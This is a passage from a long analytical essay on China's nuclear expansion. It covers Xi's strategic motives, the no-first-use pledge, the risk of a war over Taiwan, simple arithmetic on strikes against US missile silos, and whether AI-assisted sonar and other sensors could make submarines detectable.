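### Strategic counterbalance

Xi also had political reasons. In December 2012, weeks after becoming leader of the Communist Party, he told the commanders of China's missile force that the force was a "pillar of our status as a great power". He also told them to plan for "military intervention by a powerful enemy", according to an internal summary of the speech described by The Japan Times (2024). Chinese officials often use such phrases to mean the United States.

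Zhao traces what followed through speeches and official texts. In December 2015 Xi made the missile force a full military service, the Rocket Force, and told it to improve its "strategic counterbalance" capabilities. The government added that mission to its 2019 defense white paper. In March 2021 Xi told the armed forces to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrence. The five-year plan that the government published at about the same time did not include the word "accelerate".

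Strategic counterbalance means more than deterring a nuclear attack. In Zhao's interpretation, Xi expects the United States to try harder to contain China as the gap in power between them closes, and believes that visible military strength will persuade Washington to accept China's rise. A larger arsenal would then be useful even if no American president considered attacking China, because it would change how Americans judged the balance of power. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* reports a later statement of the argument, in which Zhao says Beijing believed its perceived weakness was inviting American assertiveness.

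The theory explains the speed of the buildup and the experts' confusion better than secure retaliation does. It also fits the parade of September 2025, where China showed nuclear weapons for land, sea and air together for the first time. The earlier denials, which described the missile silos as windmills, fit less well, since a government that wants to impress its rivals does not usually hide its weapons. Zhao replies that Beijing was trying to gain time and trusted American intelligence agencies to notice the silos anyway. That may be right, but then both publicity and secrecy would count as evidence for the theory. Xi's published remarks give no number of warheads, so we can't tell from them whether 1,000 would satisfy him.

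Several senior American officials, including a former head of US Strategic Command, go further. They have made versions of a claim, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, that China seeks to match or surpass the United States in both the number and quality of its nuclear weapons. Cheng thinks parity is probably not a goal, and Zhang calls it impossible. But David Logan and Phillip Saunders, two American analysts whom Cheng cites, allow that if Xi's purpose is status, he could later decide that a great power needs as many warheads as its rivals.

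### Does China's no-first-use pledge still hold?

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". It also promises never to use or threaten to use them against countries that have none. India is the only other nuclear-armed state with a no-first-use policy, and its version has conditions, as CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* explains. China's pledge matters for coercion because a threat to use nuclear weapons first is less believable from a country that has ruled it out.

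American commanders put little trust in China's no-first-use pledge. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, said in 2021 that he could drive a truck through it. Zhao writes in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026) that American strategists tend to expect that if China were losing a conventional war, it would threaten nuclear escalation to make the United States back down. They expect this because they would expect it of any nuclear power.

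Cheng finds that China still follows the policy, in its military texts and in how it operates its forces. The operational evidence is stronger, because a country that keeps nearly all its warheads away from its missiles is badly prepared to strike first without warning. The texts are more ambiguous. A 2004 Chinese military manual suggests that leaders facing a threat to their survival might consider using nuclear weapons first, or signaling that they would. Cheng thinks they probably would consider it.

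The physical evidence may soon become harder to interpret. To be able to launch on warning, China would have to keep some missiles armed and ready in peacetime, and those missiles could also be used to strike first. Outsiders would then have to rely much more on what China says.

*China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, gives a reason to think the pledge will last. It argues that Chinese strategists expect the United States to remain the stronger nuclear power but believe China is pulling ahead in conventional forces in East Asia. China would therefore rather fight a conventional war and rely on its nuclear weapons to deter the United States from escalating. This makes sense as long as China is winning. If an invasion of Taiwan were failing and Xi thought defeat might end Communist Party rule, he would have much less reason to keep the pledge.

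### Would mutual vulnerability make a war over Taiwan more likely?

The Pentagon connects China's military buildup to Taiwan. Schneider cites the Pentagon's 2025 report as saying that China aims to be able to win a "strategic decisive victory" in a Taiwan war by 2027, even if the United States takes part. The Pentagon also thinks China is seeking nuclear weapons with yields below 10 kilotons. These would suit attacks on ships or bases better than attacks on cities. Cheng thinks China probably wants such weapons partly to deter the United States from using its own, and partly to gain more freedom to act in a war over Taiwan.

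Nuclear weapons could help China there without being used. Suppose that it invades, the United States intervenes, and American forces begin to lose. If China could do little damage to the United States, Beijing would have to take seriously a president's threat to launch a nuclear strike on the invasion fleet. If China could destroy many American cities in reply, Beijing might assume that the president was bluffing. The outcome would then depend on ships, aircraft and conventional missiles close to the Chinese coast. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which one side may feel safer starting a smaller war because nuclear war has become too dangerous for both.

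The Heritage Foundation's *Advantage Over Parity* adds that China could gain leverage by having more or better nuclear weapons than the United States in one region, even while far behind overall. China has hundreds of DF-26 launchers within range of American bases, though only some have a nuclear role, and the United States has no land-based nuclear missiles in Asia. If China used a small nuclear weapon against a base, the United States would have to accept the loss or reply with weapons from submarines or bombers, and either choice could be worse than staying out of the war. But the regional count matters less than this suggests, because the United States already has low-yield warheads on submarines and does not need to fire from nearby.

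Chinese experts have a similar worry about the United States. Li Bin, one of the best known, has long argued that American nuclear superiority emboldens Washington in its dealings with China. So each side believes that a nuclear advantage makes the other more aggressive and that its own weapons are a reasonable precaution.

There are several reasons to doubt that mutual vulnerability would embolden China much. In 2019 some Chinese missiles could already reach the continental United States, so a president who used nuclear weapons over Taiwan would have risked losing cities. Going from a few vulnerable cities to many probably changes an American decision less than going from none to a few. China also could not use nuclear weapons to rescue a failed invasion without risking its own cities, and nuclear weapons would not get its troops across the strait. Chinese leaders would also have to believe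 that a war between two nuclear powers would stay limited, which nobody can guarantee.

China fought the United States in Korea from 1950 with no nuclear weapons, and clashed with the much stronger Soviet Union in 1969 when its own arsenal was tiny. Nuclear weakness did not stop China from fighting when its leaders cared enough, which suggests that they would decide whether to fight over Taiwan mainly on other grounds. But these cases can't show how China would act with 1,000 warheads, because it has never had that many.

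The buildup probably weakens American nuclear threats over Taiwan more than it strengthens Chinese ones. This matters more if the United States needs such threats. Project Atom 2025, a set of strategy papers reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), concludes that the United States may have to consider relying more on nuclear weapons to manage escalation with China. If American conventional forces become too weak to defend Taiwan, Washington would be relying on nuclear threats while China's ability to respond to them was growing.

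China's regional weapons may also reflect less planning than American analysts assume. Zhao argues that Xi gave the military a broad mandate to expand quickly and protected it from outside scrutiny. The military has become more interested in weapons for managing escalation, and could be acquiring them without anyone having decided how they fit a policy of no first use. In an earlier essay, *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China* (2022), Zhao singled out the pursuit of this kind of capability as something that would affect the whole nuclear competition between the two countries.

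### Could China disarm the United States by numbers alone?

None of the Taiwan scenarios removes the American ability to retaliate. To do that, China would need a disarming strike, and the simplest kind relies on having enough warheads. The American silos are the best test of that approach because their locations are public and destroying them depends mostly on how many warheads China has.

Suppose China aims two warheads at each of the 400 loaded silos, and each warhead has a 0.8 probability of destroying its target. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. China would use 800 warheads, and about 16 silos would survive. In general, for N silos, k warheads per silo and a success probability of p per warhead, the expected number of surviving silos is N × (1 − p)^k.

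Strictly speaking, the attack would need 900 warheads, because China would also have to target the 50 empty silos. The table covers only the 400 loaded silos and shows what would happen if China fired its entire stockpile at them. It also includes an 800-warhead attack for comparison.

| Warheads fired | Warheads per silo | Loaded silos expected to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 620 | Two on 220 silos, one on 180 | 45 |
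| 800 | Two on every silo | 16 |
| 1,000 | Three on 200 silos, two on 200 | 10 |
| 1,500 | Four on 300 silos, three on 100 | 1 |

China's 620 warheads are too few to put two on every silo. Only about 480 of them are for missiles that can reach any part of the continental United States, and firing all of those would leave at least 67 silos. China would also have to take most of the warheads out of storage first, which American intelligence might notice.

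With 1,000 warheads, China could attack every loaded American silo twice and have 200 left over. But many of those warheads would be on regional missiles, bombers and submarines. Even if China put a single-warhead missile in every new silo, its ICBMs would carry only about 600 warheads, and firing all of them would leave about 48 loaded American silos intact.

With 1,500 warheads, China could attack each silo twice and keep 700 in reserve, enough to threaten cities and perhaps deter some forms of retaliation. This is the most worrying case and the least certain, because the 1,500 figure is a forecast for 2035 that the Pentagon has stopped repeating.

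The results also depend heavily on the success rate. With two warheads per silo and a success rate of 0.9, only four silos would survive, while at 0.7, 36 would. The formula assumes that warheads fail independently. If a hidden flaw created a 10 percent chance that the whole attack would fail and every silo would survive, but the average success rate was still 0.8, the expected number of surviving silos would rise from 16 to about 44. No country has ever fired hundreds of nuclear missiles at once, so no commander could assure Xi that such a flaw did not exist.

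If the United States launched on warning, most of China's arsenal would land on empty silos.

Even a perfect attack on the silos would leave the submarines at sea. They carry roughly 600 to 900 warheads, and extra ICBMs would not help China find them. If China expanded its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 1,500 and fired them all at silos, it would destroy about eight more American missiles with one warhead each, while a single American submarine carries about 90. After firing 800 of its 1,000 warheads, China would have 200 left, or a few dozen fewer if it had also attacked ports, bomber bases and command posts. It would still face several hundred American warheads that it could not locate.

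So China cannot disarm the United States by numbers alone, at any size that American agencies have publicly forecast.

### What if China and Russia acted together?

Russia has about 4,300 warheads, according to Adevărul, so it has never needed China's help to attack the American silos. If the United States could retaliate only from silos, Russia could have threatened its ability to do so long ago. American submarines are the main reason it could not, and Chinese warheads would not change that.

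A joint attack would also be hard to arrange. The two governments would have to strike at nearly the same moment, since an attack by one would alert American forces before the other struck. More officials would know about the plan and could give it away. Each government would also have a strong reason to hold back at the last minute, because if it waited while the other fired, it would keep its arsenal and the other would take most of the retaliation. China and Russia would have to trust each other with their survival, even though Chinese and Soviet troops fought along their border in 1969.

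American planners mostly worry that Russia might attack a NATO country while the United States was fighting China, or the reverse. The United States might by then have used or lost many of its weapons in the first war. Analysts call this the two-peer problem. General Cotton of Strategic Command told senators in 2025 that China "used to be considered a lesser included case", meaning that forces sufficient to deter Russia would also deter China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote in 2026 that the United States could soon face "two nuclear peers".

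### Does the United States need more warheads?

Whether the two-peer problem calls for more US warheads depends on what they are for. Aiming two at each of China's 320 new silos would take 640. That would leave about 1,130 of the roughly 1,770 now deployed for other targets in China, all targets in Russia and a reserve. A first strike on the United States might leave only 600 to 900 warheads in total, too few to cover China's silos and also do much against Russia's forces.

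If the purpose of US nuclear weapons is to threaten retaliation so terrible that neither Russia nor China would risk it, the United States needs hardly any more weapons to deter both than to deter one. The same surviving submarines can deter both countries, because neither can know that it would be spared. The United States might have too few weapons only if it had used many of them against one country and still had to deter the other. That possibility is a reason to keep a reserve, but it would take a very long nuclear war to use up several hundred warheads on this kind of retaliation.

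Officials in both parties have considered increasing US nuclear forces. In August 2024 Vipin Narang, then a senior Pentagon official, said the government was exploring ways to add launchers or deployed warheads on land, at sea and in the air. That November the Biden administration told Congress it might have to change the size or composition of the force. Schneider, who favors a stronger response to China, wrote in July 2026 that the United States had not yet increased its deployed weapons. It could do so by loading some of the roughly 1,930 warheads it has in storage. Since New START expired, no treaty has limited how many it can deploy.

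Before he became head of Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll told the Senate that China's expansion had increased the need for a modern and flexible nuclear force (The Washington Times, 2025). In 2026 he signaled that he was open to more missile submarines than the Navy plans to build, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*.

Supporters of an increase in the US arsenal can argue that American restraint has not led China to hold back. China expanded its arsenal while New START kept the American force roughly level, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Pentagon found Beijing still had "no appetite" for arms control discussions. Allies such as Japan might also doubt American protection if the United States did nothing while China tripled its arsenal.

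Opponents reply that an American increase would confirm what Chinese leaders already suspect. Zhao says that Beijing sees the American goal of damage limitation, which means destroying enemy weapons so that fewer can be used in retaliation, as preparation to fight and win a nuclear war. If Zhang and Fravel and colleagues are right about China's motives, aiming more American warheads at Chinese silos would lead China to build more silos. If Xi mainly wants status, American restraint might not slow him much, but an American buildup might still lead him to seek a larger arsenal. Mount (2024) criticizes the debate for concentrating on the overall size of arsenals when the risk that one side uses a few nuclear weapons in a regional war is also changing. More warheads on ICBMs would do little to address that risk.

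The proposals also differ in how much they would help the United States retaliate after an attack. Second warheads on silo-based missiles would be lost with the silos unless the president launched the missiles before the attack hit them. More warheads on existing submarines would strengthen retaliation as long as the submarines stayed hidden, but the United States would lose more warheads with each submarine an enemy found and destroyed. Additional submarines would give an enemy more targets to find, but they would take many years to build, and the first of the new class is already late.

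## How are submarines detected, and what does AI add?

A Chinese disarming strike would depend on better sensors, because extra warheads would not help China find American submarines. Some analysts expect new sensors and computing to make it possible to find submerged submarines across wide areas, an outcome they call "transparent oceans". Most of these forecasts include AI because modern submarines are very quiet, and AI could help a navy pick out their sound from the background noise.

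Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined the technologies most often raised in this debate and found that only one, AI applied to passive sonar, can improve detection, and that the improvement is gradual. The physics of seawater explains much of this. Radar and other electromagnetic waves penetrate seawater to depths of a few centimeters to about 100 meters, according to Gilli and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Change and Military Power*. Sound can travel through it for hundreds or even thousands of kilometers, so navies have hunted submarines mainly by sound since the Second World War.

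### How passive sonar works

Passive sonar detects a submarine by the sound it makes, without sending out a signal. A nuclear submarine's pumps and turbines vibrate, some of the vibration reaches the hull, and the propeller adds more noise. Low-frequency sound, between about 5 and 500 hertz, travels farthest. By the time the sound reaches a hydrophone (an underwater microphone), it is much weaker and mixed with the noise of ships, waves and rain. A navy can recover some of the signal by combining and processing recordings from many hydrophones. It detects the submarine if the result stands out clearly enough from the noise.

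Engineers summarize these steps in the passive sonar equation. A detection occurs when:

SL − TL − NL + AG + PG ≥ DT

Every term is in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which adding 10 decibels multiplies the power by ten. Adding 3 roughly doubles the power, and adding 6 roughly quadruples it. The table defines the terms and gives an example with a submarine 10 kilometers away. The example's source level is close to published estimates for recent Russian submarines, and the other values are illustrative.

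| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL, source level | How much sound the submarine gives off | 110 |
| TL, transmission loss | How much the sound weakens on its way to the sonar | 80 |
| NL, noise level | Background noise, including noise from the sonar's own ship | 60 |
| AG, array gain | Improvement from using many hydrophones to listen in one direction | 20 |
| PG, processing gain | Improvement from computer processing of the signal | 15 |
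| DT, detection threshold | How far the signal must exceed the noise to count as a detection | 5 |

The submarine's sound falls from 110 decibels to 30 over 10 kilometers. The noise is at 60 decibels, a thousand times as powerful as the signal. The array and the processing together add 35 decibels of gain, which puts the signal 5 decibels above the noise, just enough to reach the detection threshold.

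The transmission loss of 80 decibels comes from the simplest model, in which sound spreads evenly in all directions over the surface of a growing sphere. Each time the distance doubles, the same energy covers four times the area, so the sound loses 6 decibels. For a distance of r meters, the loss is 20 × log₁₀(r), which gives 80 decibels at 10,000 meters.

A computer produces array gain by shifting the recordings from different hydrophones slightly in time, so that sound from one direction adds up while noise from other directions partly cancels. In ideal conditions, doubling the number of hydrophones adds 3 decibels of gain. Much of the processing gain comes from listening for longer, because a steady tone builds up while random noise averages out. Both gains are limited because, as Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces*, the ocean distorts sound differently from place to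 place and from moment to moment. Beyond a certain array length or listening time, the recordings no longer match well enough to add up.

The navy chooses the detection threshold. Because noise fluctuates, it will sometimes cross the threshold and cause a false alarm when no submarine is there. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more submarines. Gilli and colleagues note that losing a few decibels of signal can, in some conditions, cut the probability of detection from 90 percent to 50 percent.

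### How far does passive sonar reach?

The range of passive sonar depends above all on how noisy the submarine is. Gilli and colleagues collected estimates of submarine noise from open sources, which they warn may be inaccurate. Soviet nuclear submarines of the 1970s radiated 150 to 170 decibels at low frequencies, and by the 1980s newer ones radiated 110 to 130. More recently, Chinese nuclear submarines radiated about 110 to 120 decibels, Russian ones about 110, and American ones about 95.

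The sonar in the example would detect a 150-decibel submarine at 1,000 kilometers, if sound spread as simply over that distance as the example assumes. It would detect a 95-decibel submarine at only 1.8 kilometers. Much of the ocean is more than 3 kilometers deep, so an American submarine could pass directly over this sonar on the seabed there without being detected. A real seabed array might have far more gain, but the difference in range shows why methods that worked against the Soviet fleet might fail against the American one.

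Published estimates of real detection ranges vary widely. Stefanick reports a Chinese naval study of American sonar's ability to detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa. For a slow submarine, the study estimated a range of 30 to 63 kilometers for a large seabed array listening for particular tones, and 1 to 6 kilometers for an array towed behind a ship. A fast submarine makes more noise, so the estimates rise to 52 to 90 kilometers for the seabed array and 4 to 49 kilometers for the towed one. American missile submarines are quieter than Chinese ones and patrol slowly, so the ranges against them should be shorter.

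Submarines also have trouble detecting each other. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. Stefanick concludes that passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking for all submarines despite better sonar, because signal processing cannot fully make up for quieter boats and a noisier ocean.

### How much would better processing help?

If AI improved the processing gain by 6 decibels, a sonar could tolerate 6 decibels more transmission loss. Its range would double, assuming that sound spreads spherically. Doubling a sensor's range from 10 to 20 kilometers would quadruple the area it covers, from about 314 to about 1,257 square kilometers. A navy would then need about 16,000 sensors instead of about 64,000 to cover 20 million square kilometers of ocean.

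| Improvement in processing | Range of one sensor | Sensors for 20 million square km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 km | 64,000 |
| 3 decibels | 14 km | 32,000 |
| 6 decibels | 20 km | 16,000 |
| 10 decibels | 32 km | 6,400 |
| 20 decibels | 100 km | 640 |

Whether AI makes the oceans transparent depends largely on which of the gains in this table it can achieve. With a gain of 6 decibels, a navy would need tens of thousands fewer sensors, but it would still need 16,000. A gain of 20 decibels would reduce the number to hundreds, which a rich country might be able to build.

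The starting range of 10 kilometers matters just as much, and it may be too long for an American submarine. If the starting range were 1.8 kilometers, a gain of 6 decibels would extend it to about 3.5 kilometers, and covering the same area would still take about half a million sensors. By the open-source figures, Soviet submarines became about 40 decibels quieter between the 1970s and 1980s. A gain of 6 decibels would offset only a small part of such a reduction.

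The example understates the number of sensors needed. The circular areas they cover must overlap to leave no gaps, which adds about 20 percent, and a navy would need spares to replace sensors that break down. Each sensor would also need power and a way to send its data to shore, and the submarine's own side could try to destroy or deceive it.

It also treats the ocean as uniform, but differences in temperature, salinity and pressure bend sound. In some places sound curves downward and returns to the surface tens of kilometers away, in an area called a convergence zone. A sonar may detect a submarine there but miss it at half the distance, where little of the sound arrives. Stefanick cites measurements from the deep South China Sea in which background noise changed by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. Off Hainan Island, small changes in direction altered the transmission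 loss by 20 to 30 decibels. These variations are much larger than the assumed gain from AI, and they can help either side.

Detecting a submarine is only the first step toward attacking it. A passive sensor usually gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so locating the submarine takes several sensors or one that moves. The searching navy must also identify the contact as a missile submarine and track it as it moves away.

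### What machine learning does with the data

Machine learning could improve passive sonar in three ways. It can separate weak signals from noise. Engineers train a neural network on many hours of recordings until it recognizes the usual patterns of shipping, rain and whales, and can flag sounds that do not fit. Machine learning can also classify contacts by learning which combinations of tones come from a submarine and which from a fishing boat. Finally, it can combine data from several sensors.

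Stupples (2025), a professor of electronic engineering writing in The Conversation, puts most weight on the last of these. He argues that one odd sound may mean little by itself but may allow a confident detection when combined with other data. His argument holds mathematically when the sensors are close together. Properly combining the signals from four arrays can gain 6 decibels if all four receive the same signal equally well and their noise is independent. But in a network with just enough sensors to cover the ocean, usually only one or two would be close enough to receive anything useful.

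AI might also make a very large sensor network practical to run, even if it never found a signal that a good operator would have missed. No navy has enough trained operators to monitor 16,000 sensors around the clock, but software can run continuously.

Machine learning depends on examples, and recordings of quiet submarines are scarce. Gilli and colleagues write that collecting more signals from a target improves knowledge of its acoustic signature, and so the chance of detecting it again. A navy that rarely detects American missile submarines will have few samples to train a model on. Engineers could add simulated submarine sounds to real ocean recordings, but the model would learn to detect the simulated sounds, which may differ from those of a real submarine.

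Commercial progress in AI won't automatically fill this gap either. *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI*, published by the maritime security organization CIMSEC, says that private investment in AI at sea has been especially limited and that the Navy itself needs to fund machine learning for passive sonar. China presumably has the same problem, though its government may find it easier to direct companies toward military work.

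False alarms are another limit. If each of 16,000 sensors checked for a submarine once a minute, the network would make 23 million checks a day. With a false alarm rate of one in a million, it would produce 23 false alarms a day, which a navy could investigate. But a real sonar checks many directions and frequencies at once. If each sensor checked 1,000 combinations of direction and frequency every minute, the same rate would produce about 23,000 false alarms a day, while eight to ten American missile submarines are at sea.

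A navy can reduce false alarms by keeping only contacts that line up into a plausible path over time. Stefanick explains that this works until there are too many false alarms, at which point tracking software starts joining them into false tracks that look the same as real ones. Beyond a certain density of false alarms, the software can lose the real submarine, even with unlimited computing power. Better classification would help by removing false alarms before they reach the tracking software.

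Software can also avoid some errors by combining the raw recordings from all sensors before deciding whether a submarine is present. This preserves faint signals that each sensor would have discarded by itself. But the network must then carry far more data, and large amounts are slow and difficult to send through water.

Signal strength sets the hardest limit on detection. Sonar can already find sounds weaker than the noise, but only by combining enough measurements across an array and over time. If a submarine's sound is too faint for any available array and listening time, no software can recover it. Engineers have also known for decades how to build the best possible detector for a known signal in purely random noise, so a neural network cannot improve on existing methods in that case. It can do better when the noise is irregular or the signal is partly unknown, and both conditions are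 common in the ocean.

Gilli and colleagues think there is practically no room left to improve how well passive sonar distinguishes the quietest submarines from noise at long range. Sanchez expects some improvement, but neither believes AI could bring back the long detection ranges of the 1970s.

### Active sonar

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo. Quieter engines don't help a submarine hide from active sonar, so it has become more important as submarines have grown quieter. Gilli and colleagues say it would generally detect modern submarines at longer ranges than passive sonar.

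Transmission loss weakens an active sonar's sound twice, on the way to the submarine and on the way back. An improvement of 6 decibels therefore extends the range by only about 40 percent and doubles the area covered, whereas for passive sonar it would quadruple the area. Most active sonars also use higher frequencies than passive ones, between about 1,000 and 10,000 hertz, and seawater absorbs higher frequencies faster. Stefanick cites ranges of 3.5 to 5 kilometers for one such sonar in the Yellow Sea, though longer ranges are possible. A louder ping helps only up to a point, because it also produces louder echoes from the seabed, the surface and fish.

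The ping also reveals the ship that sends it. It is stronger when it reaches the submarine than when its echo returns to the ship, so the submarine can usually detect the sonar from much farther away than the ship can detect the submarine, and leave. Coatings on the submarine's hull also absorb part of the ping. A navy can partly solve the problem with multistatic sonar, which places silent receivers away from the transmitter so that the submarine's crew knows where the ping came from but not where the receivers are. Stefanick expects such systems to work best in limited areas close to a country's own coast, where it can maintain and protect them.

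### Magnetic and quantum sensors

A submarine contains thousands of tonnes of steel, which slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Aircraft have long carried instruments that measure this distortion. The instruments have a short range, about 1,000 meters according to Stefanick and up to 1,500 meters according to Gilli and colleagues, so they are useful for confirming the position of a submarine that someone has already roughly located.

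The range of magnetic detection is hard to extend because a submarine's distortion of the Earth's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance. A sensor that works at 1 kilometer would have to be 1,000 times more sensitive to work at 10 kilometers.

Quantum magnetometers measure magnetic fields through their effect on atoms or other very small systems, and can be extremely sensitive. Stupples writes that they could in theory detect a steel hull tens of kilometers away. By the cube rule, a sensor that works at 30 kilometers would have to be 27,000 times as sensitive as one that works at 1 kilometer. Stefanick mentions a more modest claim of 6 kilometers, which would require 216 times the sensitivity. At that range, covering 20 million square kilometers would still take about 177,000 sensors.

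A more sensitive magnetic sensor would not solve the problem of background noise, because it would measure the noise more precisely along with the submarine. The Earth's magnetic field fluctuates naturally, rocks on the seabed distort it, and moving seawater produces small magnetic fields of its own. In the summary of an MIT seminar, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez says that quantum sensors do not address the current technical limitations, and background noise is probably part of what he means. Machine learning could subtract some of the background if its patterns were predictable enough. Stefanick adds that very sensitive instruments would be easy to deceive with magnetic decoys.

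Other effects of a submarine are even harder to use for detection. Studies suggest that the electric field around the hull disappears into natural noise within tens of meters. A submerged submarine also barely changes the local pull of gravity, because it weighs about as much as the water it displaces. Stefanick notes that gravity measurements from ships and aircraft can only distinguish features 1 to 10 kilometers across, while a missile submarine is about 170 meters long.

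A submarine's reactor also gives off antineutrinos, particles that pass through water and steel almost unhindered. A crew could not hide them, but they almost never interact with a detector either, so the detector would have to be enormous. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied this way of finding submarines during the Cold War and was pessimistic. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) revisits the method because detectors have since improved, and accepts JASON's basic framework as sound.

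### Satellite radar

Radar cannot reach a submarine at patrol depth, but it might detect the submarine's effects on the surface. A moving submarine leaves turbulence and underwater waves, which may eventually reach the surface and change the pattern of small ripples there. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines many radar echoes into a detailed image, can measure such patterns from space, even at night and through clouds.

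The United States and the Soviet Union both intensively studied using radar to detect submarine wakes from the 1970s, and Chinese researchers have more recently published simulations of this method. According to Stefanick, the Chinese conclusions match what the United States has released. Radar can sometimes detect the wake, but the chance falls sharply when the submarine is slow or deep, when the wind is strong, and when the radar's distance is large relative to its speed. Missile submarines on patrol are both slow and deep, and Stefanick found no evidence that any satellite radar could detect them reliably while keeping false alarms low.

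AI might recognize submarine wakes too faint for a human analyst to notice. But ships, currents and wind also leave patterns on the water, and a program sensitive enough to find the faintest wakes would report many of these patterns too. To train the program, a navy would need many images of places where it knew a submarine had been.

Satellites have become much cheaper, which makes frequent observation more realistic. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) report in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that launches rose from about 100 satellites a year in the 2000s to more than 2,800 in 2023. One commercial network of 21 camera satellites can photograph the same place six times a day on average, and the company plans to raise this to as many as 30. A submarine moving at 10 kilometers an hour could travel up to 40 kilometers between observations four hours apart, so it could be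 anywhere within about 5,000 square kilometers. With 30 observations a day, that area would shrink to about 200 square kilometers.

More frequent observation would therefore make it much easier to follow a submarine that satellites could already detect, but it would not strengthen the wake left by a submarine running deep.

### Lidar

Lidar sends out pulses of laser light and measures what comes back. Blue and green light penetrate seawater better than other colors, but the water still absorbs and scatters them. Suppose the water halves the light every 20 meters. A pulse that travels down to a submarine at 200 meters and back would be halved 20 times, leaving about a millionth of it. The loss would be greater in murkier water.

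China has planned a research satellite called Guanlan with an ocean lidar. Its stated purpose is to measure properties of the water such as chlorophyll, which scientists can do with widely spaced samples taken days apart. Tracking submarines would require dense, frequent samples. Some Western analysts were alarmed when Guanlan's scientists described it as a step toward a "transparent ocean" down to about the thermocline, the layer where water temperature falls quickly with depth.

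Stefanick estimates that a satellite hunting submarines with lidar would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit an object 10 meters across three times, because a satellite in low orbit moves about 7 kilometers a second. According to one published model, each pulse would need at least roughly 1 joule to get a usable signal back from the ocean. At that energy, the laser would need an output of 2 kilowatts. A much stronger pulse would come close to the limit for eye safety.

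A single beam of this kind would also search very slowly. Each pass could check a strip no wider than the submarine's length, about 170 meters. Even if the satellite spent all its time over the right waters, it would need more than six months to cover 20 million square kilometers once. Clouds would block the beam for much of that time. Over the Taiwan Strait, for example, they cover between half and four-fifths of the sky. AI could help interpret the returning light, but it could not make the beam penetrate clouds or deeper water.

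### Will the oceans become transparent?

Sanchez used rough calculations of this kind, based on unclassified research, to assess quantum sensors, AI, satellites, new acoustic sensors and lidar. He thinks quantum and new acoustic sensors fail because they do not address what currently limits detection. Satellites and lidar would need technological advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. Published results for AI and passive sonar suggest progress that is "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades.

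His evidence is limited mainly by secrecy. A navy that had made a breakthrough in sonar processing would not publish it, so the unclassified literature may understate what AI can do. His case against the other sensors is stronger because it rests on physical limits that also apply to secret programs. Magnetic fields weaken with the cube of distance, and water absorbs light.

The best-known study on the other side is *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), from the Australian National University. It concluded that the oceans were at least "likely", and from some perspectives "very likely", to become transparent by the 2050s. It forecast that countermeasures would lower the probability only from "very likely" to "likely".

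They based this result on judgments rather than calculations of what sensors could detect. At a workshop in 2019 they listed developments that might matter, such as better batteries, underwater communications and new sensors, and judged how strongly each would influence the others. Intelfuze, a software tool designed for intelligence analysts, then combined these judgments with opinions drawn from a sample of scientific papers. In the full report, "likely" meant a probability of roughly 75 percent and "very likely" about 90 percent.

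Some of the judgments assume much of what the study was meant to test. One is that if sensors based on new science can detect the next generation of quiet submarines, then ocean sensing will very likely be good enough to detect large objects, which is almost true by definition. The difficult question is whether such sensors will exist, and the model started with a 50 percent probability that they will, for lack of prior information. The physical limits of each sensor entered the calculation only through the experts' opinions.

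Bradbury and colleagues could reply that calculations based on today's technology are a poor guide to the 2050s, when submarines entering service in the 2030s will still be at sea. They point out that few people anticipated the laser and other major discoveries. This is a fair reason to be uncertain, but a weaker reason to think the oceans are likely to become transparent, since unexpected discoveries could also help submarines hide. In an earlier paper for the same university project, the naval historian Norman Friedman predicted that missile submarines would probably become less vulnerable.

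Stupples expects change much sooner. He thinks that by the 2030s sensors may detect submarines about as easily as radar detects aircraft. He imagines swarms of uncrewed vessels, satellites that flag anomalies, and AI that combines their data and predicts where submarines will go. Seabed internet cables could serve as long lines of hydrophones, because passing sound slightly stretches their optical fibers. He cites the US Navy's Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship that has followed a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods.

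Stupples concedes that his vision is "technically ambitious" for now, and he gives no detection ranges or false alarm rates to test it against. His comparison with radar is also too favorable, since radio waves cross hundreds of kilometers of air with little loss, while only sound travels comparably well in water. Cables could supply many new listening points, but only along their routes, and they would pick up the same background noise as other hydrophones. His argument is strongest on combining many sensors, where cheap uncrewed vessels and AI would make each other more useful.

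Several specialists side with Sanchez. Clark, of the Hudson Institute think tank in Washington, writes that new sonar technologies alone will not make the oceans transparent. Cote (2019) notes that people have repeatedly feared or hoped for such a breakthrough, and calls the current fears unfounded, "at least from a US perspective". The failure of earlier predictions does not prove the current one wrong, but it suggests asking anyone who makes it for a detection range and a false alarm rate.

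### What would a warming ocean change?

Most forecasts of transparent oceans assume that the water will stay the same. Gilli and colleagues tested that assumption by simulating how sound travels under the average ocean conditions of 1970 to 1999 and those projected for 2070 to 2099. They assumed a sonar that could detect a submarine after a transmission loss of 80 decibels, as in the example above. If sound simply spread out spherically, the sonar's range would be 10 kilometers everywhere, but in the simulations it varied greatly with place and depth.

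| Area | Submarine's depth | Range, 1970–1999 | Range, 2070–2099 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the Bay of Biscay | 100 m | About 10 km | Up to almost 100 km |
| Near the Bay of Biscay | 200 m | 60 km | Under 20 km |
| Near the Bay of Biscay | 300 m | 35 km | Under 20 km |
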